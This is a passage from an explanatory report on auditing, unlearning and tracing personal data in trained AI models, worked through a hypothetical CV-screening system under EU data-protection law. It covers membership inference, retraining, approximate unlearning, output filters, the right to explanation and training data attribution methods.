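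because these values roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose the models trained without her CV average 1.4 (a probability of about 80%) and those trained with it average 2.0 (about 88%), each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The real screener gives 2.2 (about 90%). The tester compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

ratio = exp( −(2.2 − 2.0)² / (2 × 0.4²) ) / exp( −(2.2 − 1.4)² / (2 × 0.4²) ) ≈ 6.5

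The screener's confidence is 6.5 times as likely if the company trained on her CV as if it did not. LiRA flags a record as part of the training data when this ratio exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets high enough to make false alarms rare.

When a test checks whether people's data was used to train a model, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even if they are rare. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 people were in the training data, a test that detects 10% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 would, on average, flag 10 people correctly and 99 wrongly.

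| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 10 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 9,801 |

The test flags 109 people and is right about 10 of them, or 9%. With π as the share of people in the data, T as the rate at which the test catches members and F as the false alarm rate, the general formula is

share of flags that are right = πT / ( πT + (1 − π)F )

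If half the people had been in the data, the same test would be right about 91% of the people it flags. With only 1% in the data, a negative result is almost worthless. Of the 9,891 people the test doesn't flag, 90 were in the data, so an unflagged person's chance of having been in it falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

Many published evaluations assume that half the people tested were members. Jebreel and Sánchez retested LiRA under more realistic conditions, using three sets of images and one of purchase records. They assumed a strong attacker with 256 shadow models, but set members at 10% or less of the population and trained the target models with the usual precautions against fitting the training data too closely. The share of flags that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to much lower levels. The attack was weaker still against models that started from an already trained one, as the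 screener does. Repeating the training also changed which records the attack flagged at the strictest settings, although the ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) compared LiRA with a rival method, RMIA, including on a small model with 10 million parameters trained for one pass over about 524,000 examples. LiRA did better when the tester could train enough comparison models. With only 10,000 texts for comparison, RMIA at some settings identified no training examples when the tester limited false alarms to one in 10,000.

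So membership inference is a poor way to find out whether the company used one woman's CV. Looking her up in the dataset is far more reliable, and CNIL suggests that a controller that still has the data may search it first and then check whether the model has memorised what the search finds. Membership inference is more useful to the company for measuring how exposed its model is overall. An indicator that takes less computation is the average error on new records divided by the average error on training records, which Jebreel and Sánchez found to be closely related to LiRA's success. If the screener's error is three times as high on new CVs, it relies heavily on the CVs it was trained on.

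None of these tests can prove that a model is safe. As the EDPB notes, withstanding a known attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits each record's effect on the parameters and adds random noise. In its pure form, it ensures that including a record changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε = 1, no test can multiply the odds that the applicant was in the data by more than about 2.7, so a prior chance of 1% can rise only to about 2.7%.

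The guarantee covers one record, but the company has two on her. With both, the factor can be as high as e², or about 7.4, and the chance as high as 6.9%. The company can't state her protection correctly unless it knows that both records are hers. The noise also makes the model less accurate, which is the main reason few products use the method.

### The PANAME project

Smaller companies can hardly assemble such tests from research papers. In June 2025 the French data protection regulator, CNIL, announced *PANAME* (2025), short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, a project to build a software library that brings the tests together. Its partners are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research project IPoP, and the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, who are mainly responsible for the software. They planned 18 months of work, until about December 2026, with trials by public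 bodies and companies. Some or all of the library is to be open source.

According to CNIL, industry rarely runs such tests because the research is scattered, the code is experimental, and there is no common framework for writing tests. A shared library would also let a regulator compare two companies' results, which is difficult when each has designed its own attack.

A case in the HmbBfDI's annual report shows why that would help. Hamburg's police wanted to train video surveillance software on local footage. The institute developing the software said that its models store only abstract parameters, and that reconstructing the Hamburg footage is practically impossible because it makes up such a small share of the training data. The authority had no serious objections to the project. The institute may well be right, but the published account doesn't mention anyone testing its claim by attacking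 the model.

### Models that keep records and models that blend them

How hard it is to remove someone depends on the type of model. A support vector machine, an older method for sorting cases into two groups, can hold actual training examples. If the screener used one, its score for a new applicant x would be

score = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a past applicant, yᵢ is +1 if they were interviewed and −1 if they weren't, K measures how similar the two applicants are, and αᵢ and b are numbers set in training. For most past applicants αᵢ is zero, so their data doesn't need to be stored in the model. The others, called support vectors, are near the boundary between the two groups, and the model file contains the numbers from their CVs.

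The company could check whether the 2019 applicant is one of them. If she isn't, retraining without her data would give the same model. If she is, the company can delete her entry, but it should then recalculate the remaining α values, because it calculated the current ones with her data included.

Personal data is easier to remove from a retrieval database than from a trained model. Some chatbots search such a database for relevant documents and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. If a recruiter's chatbot finds the applicant's CV this way, deleting the CV from the database removes that source completely. She would have to ask whoever controls the database, which may not be the company that made the model.

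A neural network blends the effects of all its training records, so it has no single entry to delete. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that a network does not necessarily store a piece of personal data as a "discrete, addressable record", which makes access, correction and erasure difficult in practice. The available remedies are to retrain the model without the data, adjust its parameters, or block output that contains the data.

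### Retraining all or part of the model

The most reliable remedy is to delete the applicant's records and train a new model from scratch, so that nothing in the new parameters can depend on her. The company must start from the language model as its supplier delivered it, because its own fine-tuned version has already learned from her CV. It must also recompute features that depend on her record, such as the average experience for each job title.

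Retraining the scoring model might take hours. Retraining the supplier's language model to remove an old CV she posted online would cost vastly more. Full retraining also requires the rest of the training data, so a company that has deleted its dataset to comply with storage limitation can't retrain the old model this way. CNIL partly accepts this, saying that a controller that can't identify the people in its data need not keep the data just to be able to retrain.

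*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training to limit the retraining needed to remove a record. With SISA, the company divides its million records at random into 20 shards of 50,000, trains a separate model on each, and combines their scores. If the applicant's CV is in shard 7, only that shard's model was trained on it, so the company retrains on 5% of the data.

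The company also divides each shard into slices. It trains on the first slice, saves a copy of the parameters, adds the second slice, and so on. If her CV is in the last slice, the company can restart training from the copy it saved just before adding that slice. It must delete any later copies, because they depend on her CV.

The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. For 30 erasures spread at random over 20 shards,

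expected shards affected = 20 × ( 1 − (19/20)³⁰ ) ≈ 15.7

The company would therefore retrain about 16 shards, or 80% of the data. Batching still saves computation, since 30 separate retrainings at 5% each would take as much computation as one and a half full retrainings. But a company that gets many requests and handles them once a quarter gains little from SISA over ordinary retraining.

Provenance records can improve these figures. If the hospital group withdrew all its 20,000 applications, the withdrawal would affect every shard if records had been assigned at random, but only one if they had been grouped by supplier. But a model trained largely on hospital applicants would perform poorly on engineers. The company could at least put the applicant's two records in the same shard, if it knows they belong to the same person.

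SISA also has to cover every trained part of the system. If the company fine-tuned one language model on all million CVs and used it for all 20 shards, the applicant's CV would have influenced every score, and retraining shard 7 would not remove that influence.

### Unlearning without retraining

Machine unlearning can refer to any method of removing data from a model, including SISA. The cheaper, approximate methods adjust the finished parameters. The simplest reverses the training step. Training moves the parameters θ in the direction that reduces the error L on a record, and unlearning moves them the other way:

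θ_new = θ + η × ∇L(her record)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the step size. Too small a step leaves her data recoverable, while too large a step damages the model's other abilities. Most methods therefore also train on records the model should retain.

The company needs her record to do this. If it erases the record before dealing with the model, it no longer has the text whose effect it wants to reverse.

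Researchers test whether removal worked with benchmarks such as MUSE, which is built around copyrighted text, and TOFU, which uses invented people. According to *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), MUSE measures whether a model still repeats the removed text word for word, how much information about that text it retains, and how well it has kept everything else.

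Good scores on these measures can be misleading, because companies often compress a model before using it by rounding its parameters, and this can bring the removed text back. Suppose unlearning moves one parameter from 0.412 to 0.431. If compression to 4 bits leaves only values 0.125 apart, both numbers round to 0.375 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, with steps of about 0.008, the two numbers remain distinct.

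*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods for removing content from a language model with 8 billion parameters. Compressing the model to 8 bits did not undo the removal, but compressing it to 4 bits restored removed content, even in models that had passed an audit at full precision. No method achieved all three of strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression. A company should therefore test whether the content is still removed in the version it ships.

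Newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, 4-bit compression increased neither word-for-word repetition nor knowledge of the content for a set of books. For news articles, the repetition score rose from 1.1 to 5.8, which is still low, but the knowledge score rose from 19.4 to 28.8.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) applied four unlearning methods to private information and found that changing how the model chooses its next word recovered far more of it than compression did. At some settings the main attack recovered nothing, so unlearning doesn't always fail. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, adds two checks. One briefly trains the model on related material to see whether the removed facts return, and the other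 looks for traces of them in the model's internal signals.

Cooper and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Even if a record could be removed from a model perfectly, removing it is a different goal from stopping the model from producing certain content. A model that has never seen the applicant's CV may still describe her career correctly from a conference programme and a colleague's blog. One respondent to the BfDI's consultation made the same point about Mickey Mouse, who would still appear in copies and references after a developer had removed every official picture.

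The objection is strongest for famous people and characters. An applicant whose work history appears only in one CV has more to gain from removal. But the woman in the example has two records, so erasing one could leave the model with much the same information from the other.

Pesch warns that removing one person's data may also affect others, by making the data still in the model easier to extract, and concludes that filters may sometimes serve people's interests adequately. Bortnikov and Gosten analysed consultation responses and found that only 4% of the answers on people's rights described unlearning as usable, while 76% favoured measures in the system around the model.

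### Filtering the output

A filter checks a model's output and blocks or changes parts of it, leaving the parameters unchanged. LLMoin combines a denylist with a step that identifies what the user is asking for, so that Hamburg can act on objections and requests for correction or erasure without changing the language model. The HmbBfDI found the system's safeguards sufficient, partly because only a limited group of civil servants can use it.

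CNIL prefers filtering a model's answers by general rules to filtering them by a list of names. Software can recognise personal data in an answer and replace them with a code where the product doesn't need to reveal them. This protects people who have never made a request, while a list protects only the people on it. A list can also reveal who is on it. For example, if a chatbot answers questions about every nurse at a hospital except one, it reveals which nurse objected.

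Filters need fewer records than the other remedies. The company can block a name without knowing which dataset it came from, so filtering may be the only option when the training data is gone. But a filter may miss a variant spelling, and one that blocks a common name will also block answers about other people who share it.

A filter also can't make a model anonymous under the EDPB's test if someone could extract personal data directly from the parameters. Anyone who downloads or steals the model can run it without the filter. A text filter does nothing for the screener, because it outputs only scores.

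| Remedy | What changes | Records it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All parameters | The remaining data, every copy of the person's record, and each processing step | Cost |
| SISA | The affected shards | The same, and which shard and slice holds each record | Little saving when many requests come together |
| Approximate unlearning | Some or all parameters, slightly | The exact text to remove, and data for checking the result | The removed data may come back |
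| Output filter | Nothing in the model | A name or other identifier, or none for a general rule | Anyone with the parameters can avoid it |

### What the French regulator expects

CNIL's guidance of January 2026 first applies the EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous. If it isn't, the controller must find out whether the model contains data about the person making the request. For generative AI, CNIL recommends a set procedure of test prompts, and the controller may ask the person for prompts that reveal the data. If the controller finds memorised data, it should confirm this and show the person examples of the output. If it finds none but can't rule it out, it should tell the person so.

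Retraining is the first choice for correcting or erasing data in the model, where it is proportionate. The usual one-month deadline applies, and the extent of the retraining can justify extending it by two months. The company may handle several requests in one retraining. If it can't retrain in time, it can use filters until the next training run. If retraining would be permanently disproportionate, the company can use filters instead, provided it shows that they are effective and that users can't circumvent them.

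Whether retraining is proportionate depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm their disclosure could do, and what retraining would cost. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that draws on many public sources and gives users proper information about such people's functions. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model trained on real cases outputs the financial settlement of a person's claim in response to certain questions. The controller must in principle offer a solution, even though the person hadn't objected to being in the training data.

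This is more lenient than the EDPB's ChatGPT task force sounded in May 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes the task force as writing that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The two positions are easiest to reconcile for objections, because Article 21 of the GDPR weighs the person's interests against the controller's. They are harder to reconcile when the developer used the data unlawfully, because Article 17 then requires erasure and makes no exception for high cost. The regulator also warns that its position reflects current technology, so a company may later have to grant a request that it can now refuse.

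Suppose the 2019 applicant asks on 10 June, and the company finds that the scoring model has memorised her wrong label. The company has until 10 July, or 10 September with an extension. It can't wait for its usual spring retraining, because the model is small and affordable to retrain. Until the new version is ready, the company could have employers assess any new application from her without a score.

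The new version helps her only if employers install it. CNIL therefore suggests that contracts require customers to use a regularly updated version, and that developers encourage customers to delete older ones. The company would also need to record which release each employer has, because an employer running last year's copy on its own computers would keep using the wrong label.

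## Tracing a decision back to training examples

The man who scored 31 wants to know which past applications lowered his score. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR clearly entitles him to an answer, although the White Paper's call for records that would let people trace an AI system's decisions seems to imply that he should get one. An investigator could estimate the answer, but the accuracy of the estimate would depend largely on what the screening company has kept.

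### What he can ask for

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave no individual rights to people affected by AI systems (AlgoSoc, *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation*, 2024). Lawmakers later added a right to an explanation. Under the amended text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), this right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

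The employer might therefore tell him that the screener ranked all applicants, that recruiters saw only those who scored above 50, and that a long gap in his career lowered his score. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is hard to read as including other people's applications from years ago, and the employer doesn't have that training data anyway.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a job applicant a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that software makes without human involvement. An applicant could probably rely on this right if a score cut-off hid their application from recruiters. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it matters most when a recruiter reads an application and then decides on the basis of the score.

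In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman who had been refused a phone contract could use the GDPR to demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The phone company had refused her the contract, which cost €10 a month, because a credit agency's software rated her a poor risk. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, the Court said. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

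Such an explanation could be that the man would have scored 44 without the career gap. He would learn from this how a change to his CV would have affected his score, but he is asking about the effect of different training data.

He could argue that the Court reads "logic involved" broadly, as all relevant information about the procedure and principles. If the model marks down career gaps because one employer used to reject people who had them, that seems relevant. But the Court tied the explanation to how the software used the person's own data. The Austrian court had also asked where the rating's parameters came from, but the Court's answer did not cover this.

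A court-appointed expert had wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman was scored, so that the woman could check her own score. The Court held that when an explanation would contain other people's data, the company must give that data to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. A request for individual training records would at best be handled the same way. The man can probably learn that the model was trained on earlier employers' interview decisions, but not whose applications counted against him.

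### Removing one record at a time

Training data attribution estimates which training examples most influenced an output. The usual definition of influence is leave-one-out: remove one record, train the model again, and see how the output changes. If θ₋ᵢ stands for the parameters after training without record i, and x for the man's application, then

effect of removing record i = f(x; θ₋ᵢ) − f(x; θ)

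A positive number means the record had lowered his score. Computing this for every record takes a million retrainings, which would take one machine almost 230 years at two hours each.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function measures what happens when a record counts slightly less in training, and extends that effect in a straight line to removing the record altogether:

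effect of removing record i ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

- n is the number of training records, and zᵢ is record i with its outcome.
- ∇L(zᵢ) shows how the error on record i changes as each parameter changes. It is large when the model fits that record badly.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error on all records curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. If the other records hold a parameter firmly in place, removing one record hardly moves it.
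- ∇f(x) shows how the man's score responds to a small change in each parameter. The ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

Suppose a toy screener has a single parameter, θ, and computes score = θ × years of experience. It learned from four past applicants whom recruiters had rated out of 100, and its error on each is ½ × (score − rating)². The θ that minimizes the total error is the sum of years × rating divided by the sum of years², which is 250/25 = 10. The man has 3.1 years of experience, so he scores 31.

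| Past applicant | Years | Rating | Estimated change in his score without them | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 20 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Ben | 2 | 30 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Carla | 2 | 25 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| David | 4 | 30 | +5.0 | +13.8 |

For David, the model predicts 40 and the recruiters gave 30, so ∇L is 4 × (40 − 30) = 40. H is the average of years², or 6.25, and ∇f is 3.1. The estimate is ¼ × 3.1 × 40/6.25, or about 5. Retraining without David gives θ = 130/9, or about 14.4, which raises the man's score to 44.8.

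The formula correctly shows that only David lowered the score, but it badly underestimates by how much. David's long career gives him more weight in this model than the other three combined, so removing him is a large change, and the straight line is accurate only for small changes. A single record rarely has that much weight in a set of a million.

The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. For a model with 10 million parameters, the matrix H has 100 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the error has a single lowest point, whereas training a neural network can end at many different sets of parameter values.

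### How well the estimates match retraining

One of Koh and Liang's examples resembles what the man is asking for. They trained a simple model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many other children. Koh and Liang then calculated how much each training patient had influenced the prediction for one of these misjudged children. The four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's parameters had not revealed the cause.

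Attribution to single records is most useful when few people in the data resemble the person affected. If the man has a rare foreign qualification that only four past applicants shared, their outcomes could have affected his score a great deal. With an ordinary CV, hundreds of thousands of records probably each moved his score by a tiny amount.

Koh and Liang also tested a neural network with 2,616 parameters and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The estimates were less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi measured how well the estimates ranked records by their effect on a difficult test image of a handwritten digit. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a similarly small network but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet,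 a set of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

Some of that failure may come from the check. Basu and colleagues found that retraining without one photograph gave inconsistent results on ImageNet, because a little extra training on the full dataset could change the output more than removing the photograph did. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) therefore re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

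The random seed also adds noise to every retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared this noise with the effect of changing the training data. The noise had 3.4 times the variance of the effect in an image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 times the variance in two language models.

Researchers now usually test an attribution method by removing many records at once. They train models on random subsets of the data and check whether the method ranks the models' results in the right order. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, averaged over several outputs, is called the linear datamodeling score.

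MAGIC has the best results on this score. It works backwards through the training run and adds up each record's contribution at every step. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data at a time. MAGIC scored 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. Its accuracy fell as they removed more of the data.

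MAGIC also fits the man's question better than most methods do, because he wants to know about the release that scored him. It predicts how one particular model would have behaved, with the same starting parameters and order of records, whereas the others predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. For each score examined, the computation takes three to five times as long as the original training.

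Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a paper on open-source attribution software, compared four methods with 400 retrainings of GPT-2.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | What it needs from the training run |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | The whole run, step by step |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | A few saved checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | One copy of the model |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | One copy of the model |

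If a company kept only its finished model, an investigator who could not repeat the training run would therefore have only the two weakest methods in the comparison.

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on biology texts. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential raised the model's error on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. This is good evidence that attribution can work for the fine-tuning data of large models, but nobody has done the same for the full text on which a large language model was first trained.

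Attribution methods can also do worse when many training documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each answer came from. With one document per fact, TRAK, a common method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Changing how the methods measure error and counting only the most relevant words in each document improved results by 35 to 72 percentage points. A million CVs contain the same patterns many times, so methods without these changes might do badly on them too.

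### Matching text is different

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, looks more like the tracing that the White Paper's wording suggests. A user clicks on a sentence in a chatbot's answer and sees training documents that contain the same words. The software searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). An index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the software can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest word-for-word matches, keeps the more distinctive ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

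A match shows that the words appear in a training document, but not that the model wrote them because of that document. If a thousand web pages give the year a tower opened, the model would probably give the same year if any one of them were removed. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output.

Text matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match.

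In some tests, ordinary text search is better than attribution at finding the right documents. Yu and colleagues saw this with their invented facts, which contained unusual names that were easy to search for. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removed the advantage of shared wording, and attribution then did better. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared the two by retraining. Retraining without the texts found by its attribution method left the model less likely to produce a given passage than retraining without the texts found by text search.

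OLMoTrace could not help the man, because a score of 31 contains no text to match. The company could search for CVs like his, but similarity doesn't show whether a record raised or lowered his score. For example, the record of a nearly identical applicant who got an interview probably raised it.

### What an investigator could do now

An inspector with access to the training data has three main options.

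| Method | What it could show | What the company must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to single records | A few unusually influential applications, if there are any | The release that scored him and its exact training data; for MAGIC, also the starting parameters, settings, seeds and order of records |
| Attribution to groups | Which suppliers' data probably lowered his score | The same, plus the supplier of every record |
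| Retraining without a supplier | How his score changes without that supplier's data | All the data with suppliers marked, the code for every processing step, and the language model as it was before fine-tuning |

All three also need the log entry that shows which release scored him, and the employer may delete that after six months.

Attributing a decision to single training records is the least reliable option for an ordinary applicant. It still helps find records worth checking, such as a mislabelled application. Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter by flipping the labels of 10% of its training emails and simulating an inspection. Checking the most influential emails first uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking at random.

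Influence estimates are more promising for groups of examples than for single ones. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) applied influence functions to simple models to predict the effect of removing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The predicted effects were usually too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. In a separate test on data from paid online workers, a worker's influence did not depend on how many examples they had supplied. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that the largest of the 41 suppliers had the most influence.

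*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that adding up the scores of single records can still miss the joint effect of several groups. Suppose two employers both rejected people with career gaps. Removing one employer's data might change nothing, because the model can learn the same pattern from the other's. The inspector should therefore also test suspicious suppliers together.

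Retraining avoids most of these approximations. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, calls retraining without a group the "natural gold standard" but finds it too expensive for large models. The screener's scoring model is small enough. If retraining on the same data moves the man's score at random with a standard deviation of s points, and the inspector trains k models with a supplier's data and k without, the smallest effect that stands out clearly is about

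d = 2 × √(2s²/k)

With s = 2 and k = 5, the inspector could detect a change of about 2.5 points. Testing all 41 suppliers this way would take 210 training runs, including the five on the full data. At two hours per run, this would take two and a half weeks on one machine. Detecting a single record that moved the score by 0.001 points would require a k of 32 million.

The company could not remove sources from its supplier's language model, because it has neither the training text nor the computing power to retrain the model. It could put a different language model into the screener and compare the scores, but the two models would differ in much more than their training data.

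The inspector should choose the method before seeing any results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Both a company accused of discrimination and a claimant would have a reason to do this.

Suppose the man's score rises from 31 to 43 when the inspector leaves out one employer's data. The inspector then knows which employer to investigate, but not whether it discriminated. It may have had good reasons to turn down applicants like him, or it may have recorded interviews differently from other employers. To find out, the inspector would have to read the applications it received and learn how its recruiters made their decisions.
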